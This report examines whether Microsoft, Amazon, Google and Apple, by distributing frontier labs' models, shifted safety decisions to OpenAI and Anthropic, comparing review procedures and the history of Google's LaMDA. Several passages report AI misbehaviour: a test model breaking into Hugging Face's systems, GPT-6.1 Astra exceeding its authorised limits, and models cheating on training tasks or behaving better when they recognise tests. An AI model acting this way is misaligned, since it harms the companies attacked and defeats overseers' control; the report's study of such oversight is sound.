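# Whether buying frontier AI models from labs moved safety decisions from large technology companies to the labs

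## Who builds the models, who sells them, and what counts as a safety decision

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier labs are companies that do little besides train these models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). Instead of dealing with the lab, many customers get its model from an incumbent, a large technology company such as Microsoft or Amazon that had products and customers well before generative AI. An incumbent that offers another company's model, in its own software or through its cloud, is a distributor.

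When one company builds a model and another sells it, it is less clear who decides whether the model is fit to sell. A common account is that large technology companies had long review procedures and much to lose, while the labs had small teams intent on making models more capable. If that is right, a large company that bought a model instead of building one also handed the lab decisions that its own reviewers would have made, perhaps without anyone intending it.

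Some companies both build AI models and sell models built by others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the ties between some 9,700 organisations. It calls one firm "upstream" of another if the first supplies something the second needs for its AI work, and it stresses that a firm is often upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. Amazon, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models, owns part of Anthropic and trains its own models.

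### The main arrangements

| Distributor | Builder | Since | What the distributor offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 2019 | OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products and on its cloud, Azure |
| Google | Anthropic | 2023 | Claude on Google Cloud |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 2023 | Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models |
| Apple | OpenAI | 2024 | ChatGPT inside Siri and Apple's operating systems |
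| Microsoft | Anthropic | 2025 | Claude on Azure |
| Apple | Google | 2026 | Apple's own models, built on Google's Gemini |
| Amazon | OpenAI | 2026 | OpenAI's models on Bedrock |

Microsoft's tie to OpenAI is the oldest and the closest. It began when Microsoft put $1 billion into the for-profit arm of OpenAI, then a small research lab, as the newspaper Ámbito recounts in *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. In return, Microsoft became the only company that could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses, and Azure became the only cloud OpenAI could run on. By October 2025 Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion, according to Fortune (2025), and held about 27% of OpenAI.

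Anthropic's backers include three large technology companies. It chose Google Cloud as its cloud provider in February 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and Google was taking roughly 10% of the startup for $300 million, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Mollman (2023). Within months, Amazon committed up to $4 billion. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Microsoft's Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (Anthropic, 2025). That deal made Claude the only frontier model then available on all three of the largest clouds, according to a Microsoft blog post quoted in THE Journal's *AI Giants Form Partnership with Multibillion-Dollar Investments and Massive Azure Compute Deal* (2025). In April 2026, Amazon added $5 billion and may add another $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic*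 (2026). Google committed $10 billion that month, with $30 billion to follow if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

Apple is an exception because its 2026 arrangement has one large technology company supplying another, and the buyer does some of the building. Under the 2024 arrangement, Siri could pass a question to ChatGPT, but only after asking the user (OpenAI, 2024). Now Apple will build the next generation of its own models on Gemini and run them on its own devices and servers, according to the joint statement that Google (2026) published.

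### The April 2026 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI

For most of the period, Microsoft's position depended on exclusivity. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) would remain exclusive to Microsoft's Azure cloud until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had once had the sole power to declare that AGI had arrived, which gave it a possible way out of the partnership. The October terms required an independent panel to verify any such declaration.

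The arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI had signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon in November 2025, and by March 2026 Microsoft was considering legal action over it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI ends exclusive partnership with Microsoft, AWS welcomes models*. The Information reported that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon was the immediate reason for new talks, according to The Decoder's summary in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

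On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the result. OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft posted the same wording. Techzine took it to mean unable *or* unwilling, which is surely the sensible reading, since a company that cannot support a capability has no need to choose not to.

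On that reading Microsoft may decline a model, but its refusal now has less effect. In February 2026 the two companies were still affirming that Azure was the exclusive home of OpenAI's basic, "stateless" API, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI's 110B raise and says 'we're still good'*. A refusal by Microsoft could then, at least on paper, have kept a model out of that API altogether. Since April a refusal keeps the model off Azure only, and OpenAI can take it to Amazon. The day after the April change, OpenAI (2026) put GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, on Amazon's Bedrock in a limited preview. By December its chief executive, Sam Altman, was promising to release future cybersecurity models simultaneously on OpenAI's own platform and Bedrock, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *AWS 與OpenAI推聯合前線部署和2500萬美元資安抵用金 強化安全AI代理* (2026).

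Neither the October nor the April announcement mentions a right for Microsoft to stop a release on safety grounds. They also don't mention the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies set up in 2021 to review models above agreed capability thresholds. Any say Microsoft has over OpenAI's releases must come from terms outside these announcements or from its influence as a large shareholder.

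### Five kinds of safety decision

A safety decision is a decision to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model or product because of the harm it might do. These decisions cover what to train, whether to release it, which safeguards to build in, which uses to allow, and when to withdraw it. A company can control some of them and have no control over the others.

The safety work a company can do on a model depends largely on whether it has the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A company with the weights can alter the model and examine its inner workings. A distributor that lacks them and had no part in the training can send the model inputs and study its outputs. That is enough for red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, but it is a poor basis for judging what the model might do if someone removed its safeguards.

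Such a distributor does not decide **what to train**. It has bargaining power because labs need enormous amounts of computing. Google's April 2026 deal with Anthropic, for example, included five gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). Cen and colleagues cite work arguing that firms that control scarce resources can indirectly control risks further down the chain. But even if a distributor could in theory withhold computing, the lab still chooses the data, the methods and when to stop training.

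**Whether to release** a model involves two decisions. The lab decides whether to release it at all, and the distributor decides whether to offer it to its own customers. The distributor doesn't need the model's weights to do this, because it can leave a product out of its catalogue or ship it late.

**Which safeguards to build in** is similarly split between labs and distributors. The lab trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A distributor can filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit who may call it, and log what it does. Amazon (2026) lists guardrails, access management and logging among the controls that OpenAI's models "inherit" on Bedrock. In December 2026 Amazon previewed Greenlight, which turns a customer's plain-language instructions for an AI agent into rules that software can check separately from the model (ETV Bharat, *AWS re:Invent 20926*, 2026). Such checks work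 regardless of who trained the model. They can block an agent from issuing an unauthorized refund, but they can do little about an answer that is harmful in a way the rules don't cover.

**Which uses to allow** is the decision most open to a distributor, because the distributor has the contract with the customer. Apple makes a small decision of this kind when it prompts users before sending a question to ChatGPT. Amazon makes a larger one with the cybersecurity models that OpenAI offers through Bedrock, which are available only to eligible customers, who enrol through OpenAI or their Amazon account team. Amazon also advertises that no one can access customers' prompts or outputs on the first two of these models, which it began to offer in August 2026. A bank testing its own defences would insist on that confidentiality, but it also means that no person at either company can read what an approved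 customer is doing, so safety depends heavily on screening customers before they get access.

**When to withdraw a model** is also up to each company, but only for its own products. A distributor can quickly remove a model from its service, but this doesn't affect the model's availability elsewhere. The lab can remove it from the lab's own products, but it is unclear from the announcements whether distributors must then do the same. Apple's Gemini-based models will run on Apple's hardware, so a recall would probably need Apple's cooperation.

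Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI is an exception. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would lapse by 2030 at the latest, but it kept its rights to model weights, architecture and code for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which the terms expressly excluded from that category. The April 2026 announcement does not repeat this detail and refers only to a licence for "models and products". If the rights survive, and nothing in the announcement suggests otherwise, Microsoft can in principle test and modify OpenAI's models in ways that Amazon, which only distributes them, cannot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was talking about products when he told investors that the company planned to "fully exploit" its access, as reported in eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*.

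### Two rival claims

One view is that buying models from labs let large technology companies sell models their own reviewers would have stopped. A company that builds a model has to ask whether it should exist and whether it should carry the company's name. When the company instead buys a finished model, that model is often already public, and a competitor will sell it if the company doesn't. The company's responsible-AI review, which checks products against rules on fairness, privacy, harmful content and the like, then covers only what the company builds around the model. If something goes wrong, the company can point to the lab. On this view, this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith, because the question that used to lead reviewers to say no was no longer being asked.

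The opposite view is that outsourcing put the decisions with people who understood the models, and then added a second check. Reviewers who know how to test a hiring tool for bias may not know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The labs built the tests for that, known as frontier risk assessment. The model must then also pass a review by the distributor, which has different expertise and an older reputation to protect. The companies described their arrangements in similar terms. In *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the Amazon deal, Anthropic kept its governance unchanged and promised to test new models before deployment, while Amazon committed to safety best practices on Bedrock. Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) mentions joint work to advance safety standards. Promises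 in press releases are weak evidence that anyone carried out a second check.

Cen and colleagues partly support each side. They note that specialisation lets organisations develop practices suited to their own part of the work, but also that responsibility fragments when many organisations produce a system together.

I think the two camps disagree about whether the second check could produce a refusal, and whether it did. The companies' incentives give some reason to doubt it. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of its revenue by Ámbito's account, and a reviewer who blocks an OpenAI model blocks some of that income. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon also compete with the labs they finance, which gives them some motive to find fault with the models they resell.

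### Why the comparison needs companies that built their own

When a distributor sells a model bought from a lab and the model causes harm, the decision to buy may not be the cause. The same incumbent might have released a model of its own just as quickly, because the market was moving and its executives did not want to be last. Incumbents that built in-house over the same years, chiefly Google and Meta, provide a comparison. If their reviewers held back systems of the kind that distributors were selling, that would support the claim that buying was to blame. If Google and Meta shipped comparable products with comparable faults, competition explains more than outsourcing does.

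The comparison is imperfect, since Google and Meta were reacting to the labs. The same reviewers may have made cautious in-house decisions before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and hasty ones afterwards because they were under different pressure, so dates matter as much as company names. Google also belongs in both groups, because it builds Gemini and distributes Claude. A second comparison became possible in 2026, when Microsoft unveiled seven models of its own while still selling OpenAI's, as HotHardware reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

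The other half of the premise, that decisions went to lean teams focused on capabilities, fits the labs of 2022 fairly well but has become much less accurate since. Google reportedly bought a tenth of Anthropic for $300 million in early 2023, which implies a valuation of about $3 billion. In April 2026 Google and Amazon invested at a valuation of $350 billion, more than a hundred times as much. OpenAI, a small research lab in 2019, was valued at $730 billion by February 2026 and had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure. "Focused on capabilities" was always a doubtful description of Anthropic, which introduced itself in 2023 as an AI safety and research company and by 2026 was giving outside evaluators from the nonprofit METR nearly the same access as its employees. But a lab's valuation doesn't show how many safety reviewers it has, and the group with authority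 to delay a launch can stay small while the lab grows a hundredfold.

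## Two kinds of review: Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Microsoft and OpenAI both review AI systems before release, but they look for different harms. Microsoft's responsible-AI review follows the company's rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. Its reviewers start with a product and the people it might affect, such as a patient whom a hospital's software moves down a waiting list. OpenAI's review follows a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under this policy, called the Preparedness Framework, reviewers start with a model and ask whether it could help someone kill thousands of people. When Microsoft sells an OpenAI model, the model should in principle pass through both reviews, and the question is which harms both would miss.

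### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft wrote the Standard in 2019 and revised it in 2022, before ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, which appears to describe the Standard as it stood before a 2026 rewrite, lists 14 goals under six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each goal has requirements, the steps a team must take. The main instrument is the impact assessment, a document in which the team building a system records how it meets each goal. A team building a hiring tool, for example, would have to show that the tool treats similar groups of applicants alike.

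According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the process now begins with an employee answering a few factual questions about a planned release. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and a matching list of requirements. The team then identifies the risks, tests for them and adds safeguards. Before release, central reviewers check that the team has dealt with the risks it found. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features this way between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week.

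Some cases also go to the Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide policy and examines what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. A case counts as sensitive if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare would
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble

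The Office received more than 450 of these cases in the same twelve months, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. Over 30% concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

It is less clear what happens when the Office and a product team disagree. Microsoft describes the Office's work as "guidance" and, in its online overview, as "hands-on counseling" for sensitive cases. Such advice may be hard to ignore, but that is not the same as a veto. The Responsible AI Council, which is above the Office, holds quarterly oversight meetings led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so he has a direct stake in shipping the products he helps oversee.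 A committee of the board oversees the whole programme.

Microsoft red-teams far fewer releases than it reviews. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 1.5 times as many as the year before, and concentrates on new and high-impact technology. Even if every operation had covered a different release, most of the 2,500 releases would have relied instead on tests by their product teams and on automated measurement. For the most serious risks, Microsoft also worked with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialise in subjects such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

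### What the 2026 rewrite changed

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new Standard. It divides AI technology into models, platform services (the tools customers use to build their own systems) and applications. Core requirements apply to every layer, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents, or chatbots that hold long personal conversations. Microsoft can therefore tighten the rules for agents, for example, without revising the whole document. The requirements for frontier models also bring in Microsoft's own safety framework, so the Standard now covers more than the everyday harms Microsoft designed it to address. Microsoft's blog post *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems with the strongest cyber capabilities, to which the company applies some of its most rigorous measures.

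The most telling change for a distributor is a new Deployer Chapter, which covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies for its own staff or for customers. Microsoft had been selling products built on OpenAI's models for years before it added this chapter.

The chapter may not close the gap it seems to address, because it covers other companies' applications and Copilot is Microsoft's own, even when it runs on an OpenAI model. Copilot presumably comes under the Developer Chapter, with the model as one component. Microsoft illustrates model-level review only with its own models, such as MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Image-2. That is natural, since a company can document its own training data and design choices far more easily than a supplier's, but it leaves open how many of the model-level requirements Microsoft can apply to a model it did not train.

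### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, about a year after it launched ChatGPT. *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version published that April, is about "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly cause harm on that scale, tests can measure it, the harm would be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. Three categories of capability meet those criteria, and each has two thresholds.

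| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
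| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, judged by its skill as a researcher or by a sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024 |

A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it and suitable security during development. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Microsoft's published description of its pre-release reviews contains no rule as blunt as this.

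The procedure starts with automated tests. OpenAI runs them on the most capable configuration of the model, with the best available tools, and on a version that almost never refuses. Otherwise, a model trained to decline questions about pathogens might appear less capable than it is. A distributor without the model's weights can't easily make such a version, so it generally has to leave this test to the lab.

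Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. They consider both a malicious user and a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions. The group can then recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards.

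The group can only recommend, however, and OpenAI gives the final decision to its chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. At both companies, expert reviewers advise and executives decide, though OpenAI says so much more explicitly.

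The Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

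### Safety cases and stage-by-stage review

OpenAI added to this procedure several times in 2026. In May it published a separate document on its compliance with new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

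In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI called them an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries. The paper's guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. Their recommendations include tamper-proof records of what agents do, penalties for models that cheat on their training tasks, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested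 before the run stops.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, along with safety reviews between three stages. In the research stage, the model trains in isolated environments with no live internet access. It then moves to internal deployment, where OpenAI's staff use it for real work, and then to outside customers. OpenAI relies on isolation early on, when it knows least about how the model behaves, and increasingly on the model's own behaviour as it gives the model more access.

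Staff can also intervene faster. A "Control Room" can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Speed matters because an agent can do damage during training, long before a release meeting. But OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, so the new process doesn't guarantee that the group will review each one.

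### The procedures side by side

| | Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with the 2026 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Object reviewed | Models, platform services and applications, with extra review for sensitive uses | Frontier models and powerful agents, during training, internal use and release |
| Harms covered | Unfairness, injury, loss of rights, privacy and security failures, unreliable output; since 2026, frontier risks as well | Biological, chemical and cyber attacks, runaway AI research, and models that evade control |
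| Evidence used | Questionnaires, impact assessments, product tests, red-teaming of selected systems | Capability tests on versions that rarely refuse, safeguards reports, expert and outside testing |
| Who decides | The product's leadership, after central review (inference) | The chief executive or a designee, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Who can overrule | Senior executives and the board (inference) | The board |
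| What is published | Yearly totals, selected case studies, and documentation for individual models and products | For major releases, test results and the reasons for the decision, with redactions |

The comparison on evidence became less lopsided in late 2026. OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models, code and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their evidence will be harder to dismiss than OpenAI's own, though access does not give them a say over releases. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The outcome could matter more than any description of procedure, because the suit concerns what people at the company did with the rules they had.

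### GPT-6 Astra under both procedures

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

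The pause was partial. By mid-August some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This can be read as consistent with the Framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified new controls and then allowed the work that met them to proceed. But in 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models became Critical, and in August 2026 it was still rewriting the Framework.

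On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, its first model at that level. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, Agence France-Presse reported.

Now suppose a Microsoft team wants to put Astra into Copilot. Microsoft's side of this example is inference from its published rules.

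The team would answer the questionnaire, and its answers should trigger the requirements for frontier models and agents. Reviewers would want to know which files and accounts Astra can reach inside a customer's company, whether a malicious email could hijack it, which actions need a person's approval, and whether the customer can see what it did. If a hospital wanted to use Astra to rank patients, the case would go to the Office of Responsible AI.

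It is harder to say whether Astra's hacking ability would itself make the case sensitive, because none of the three criteria mentions cyberattacks. A careful reviewer could apply the criterion on injury, since someone might use the model to attack a hospital or a power grid, but a less careful one could decide that it doesn't apply because Copilot is office software. The new scenario requirements make the outcome depend less on that judgement, which is probably the rewrite's biggest practical benefit for a case like Astra.

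Microsoft's review would miss most of what happened before Microsoft received the model. If Astra had tried to escape its training environment, Microsoft would learn of it only if OpenAI disclosed it or Microsoft had a contractual right to the records. Microsoft also could not easily discover whether Astra had recognised its safety tests and behaved better in them. And a review before a product's release cannot prevent harm that a model does during training.

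OpenAI's procedure has the opposite weakness, because the Framework covers only severe harms. Its reviewers would ask whether Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, whether criminals could get past its refusals, and whether it might attack someone of its own accord. Under the Framework, they would not ask whether Astra ranks patients fairly, gives a teenager bad advice, or emails a confidential spreadsheet to the wrong person. OpenAI notes that it has other safeguards for lesser harms, but these are outside the Framework, so its thresholds don't apply to them.

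The definition of severe harm would also exclude that summer's Hugging Face breach, because a break-in at a single company comes nowhere near hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Framework's cyber thresholds would cover a model's ability to carry out such attacks, and it requires safeguards against misaligned models at High and above. But a company that looks mainly for catastrophes can easily treat a smaller incident as someone else's responsibility until it happens.

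Neither company's reviewers are well placed to judge Astra and Copilot together, because OpenAI may not know everything Copilot will connect the model to, and Microsoft may not know everything about the model itself. Access to a company's email and passwords is a large part of the risk from a model that can break into well-defended systems. Someone has to test the two together, with the model's safeguards weakened as a determined attacker would weaken them, but the published rules do not clearly assign that job.

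### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before OpenAI had one. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level came with security measures and limits on deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that its use of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallels a later version of Anthropic's policy.

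In the early versions, Anthropic also pledged that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. This was the strongest promise in either lab's policy, since it bound Anthropic regardless of what its competitors did.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version of the policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy instead relies on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

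A serious argument for the change is that if the most cautious lab stops while the others carry on, they will build the dangerous model anyway, and the cautious lab will have less influence over how the industry handles it. But when no lab has a significant lead, every lab can make this argument. After February, OpenAI's rule for Critical models was stricter on paper than anything in Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI's provision for relaxing its safeguards also depends on what competitors do.

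The change shows distributors that a lab can revise its safety framework. A company that decided to sell Claude in 2025 partly because Anthropic had promised to pause was relying on a promise that Anthropic could withdraw on its own.

### How compliance-heavy was Microsoft?

Microsoft can fairly be called compliance-heavy, especially by the standards of a small lab. Its staff analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the Standard. The company has certified Copilot and other products against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It reports that 99% of employees have completed a business conduct course that prominently covers responsible AI.

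In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team as part of wider layoffs, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. Platformer obtained a recording from that reorganisation in which John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told staff that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly.

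Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, both in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, who heads the Office, said nearly 350 people did this work, just over a third of them full time. If those figures are right, cutting seven people, or even 30, did not dismantle the programme.

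But headcount is not a full answer to the criticism, because the team did a different job. Its members worked with designers and engineers while products were still being developed. One former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the Office's principles without knowing how to apply them, and that the team's job was to show them how. Microsoft kept the people who wrote the rules and checked whether products met them, but lost some of those who could change a product before it reached review. The layoffs may therefore have made Microsoft more compliance-heavy, with more procedure relative to judgement.

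Montgomery's remarks suggest that buying OpenAI's models increased the pressure on Microsoft's own safety staff, because executives had a finished model they could ship immediately. This differs from handing decisions to the lab, since the reviewers kept their formal role but had less time and fewer colleagues working at earlier stages.

### Has either procedure stopped a release?

Microsoft's strongest example predates its generative AI products. When it published the 2022 version of the Standard, it announced that it would retire features of its facial analysis service that were meant to infer people's emotions, gender and age. Microsoft was already selling these features, but it judged that the science was doubtful and that they could lead to discrimination. However, it owned the technology outright, and the features were a minor part of its business.

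The figures for 2025 and 2026 are less helpful because they count the cases reviewed, not how they ended. Nearly 2,500 reviews could include hundreds of refusals or none. Some of the best outcomes would also leave no public trace, such as when a reviewer persuades a team to drop a bad feature during design. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the reviews did nothing, but it isn't evidence that they had much effect.

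More recently, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor. It wrote in November that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to a Reuters summary of reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a flagship product was costly, and the decision counts against the view that OpenAI cares only about capabilities, but it followed months of incidents and public pressure. The Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release under the Framework, so the decision is evidence that OpenAI's leaders were willing to wait, not that its reviewers could have made them.

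A Critical rating has not kept models off the market. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla, its maker, has begun to fix. Limited release may well be the right policy for a tool so useful to defenders. As with the cyber models on Bedrock, safety then depends on who gets access, and a distributor with a large sales force and long-standing corporate accounts can choose customers at least as well as a lab can.

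## Google's LaMDA, 2020 to 2023: a chatbot held back for fear of reputational damage

For about three years, Google refused to release a chatbot that its own researchers wanted the public to use. This is a much clearer example of an incumbent refusing than anything in Microsoft's published review figures. Google had built the system itself, so no supplier was pressing it to launch. It reversed its decision less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

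### Meena and LaMDA

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes its training on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, against 86% for people and 56% for Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot. The test did not measure safety, and it caught factual errors only when a crowdworker noticed them.

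In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explained that Google was not releasing an external research demo of Meena for now because of the challenges of safety and bias.

Daniel De Freitas started the project, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer (the design behind modern language models), joined him later. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into Google Assistant and offer a public demo, but executives repeatedly turned them down, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report published by Fox Business. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, said Google's leaders rejected even a limited release because Meena fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A Google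 spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for "various reasons".

The team made the chatbot larger and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. In its announcement, *LaMDA*, Google called minimising risks such as bias, hateful speech and misleading information its "highest priority". The public still could not use the system. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise a release, and they left late that year to found a chatbot company, Character.

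Google came closer to releasing LaMDA to the public in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version that May but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside Google. This is his own account, given after Google had fired him. In August the company opened a few demos to the public through an app called AI Test Kitchen. One let people have an open-ended conversation "about dogs and only dogs" (Google, 2022).

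### The December 2022 staff meeting

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Within weeks, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move conservatively because of "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, drawing on a CNBC report. Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

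They worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in products people already relied on. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, someone who had seen LaMDA produce hateful misinformation might begin to doubt Google's search results. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and safety, and criticised competitors' models for making things up. But he said Google wanted to put language models into prominent products once it could get them right.

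### How serious LaMDA's faults were

The best evidence that these concerns were genuine is a paper that De Freitas and Shazeer helped write. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found that making the model bigger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. They therefore trained it to score its own draft replies. LaMDA produced several drafts, discarded any that scored too low on safety, and sent the best of the rest. They also taught it to look up facts with a search tool.

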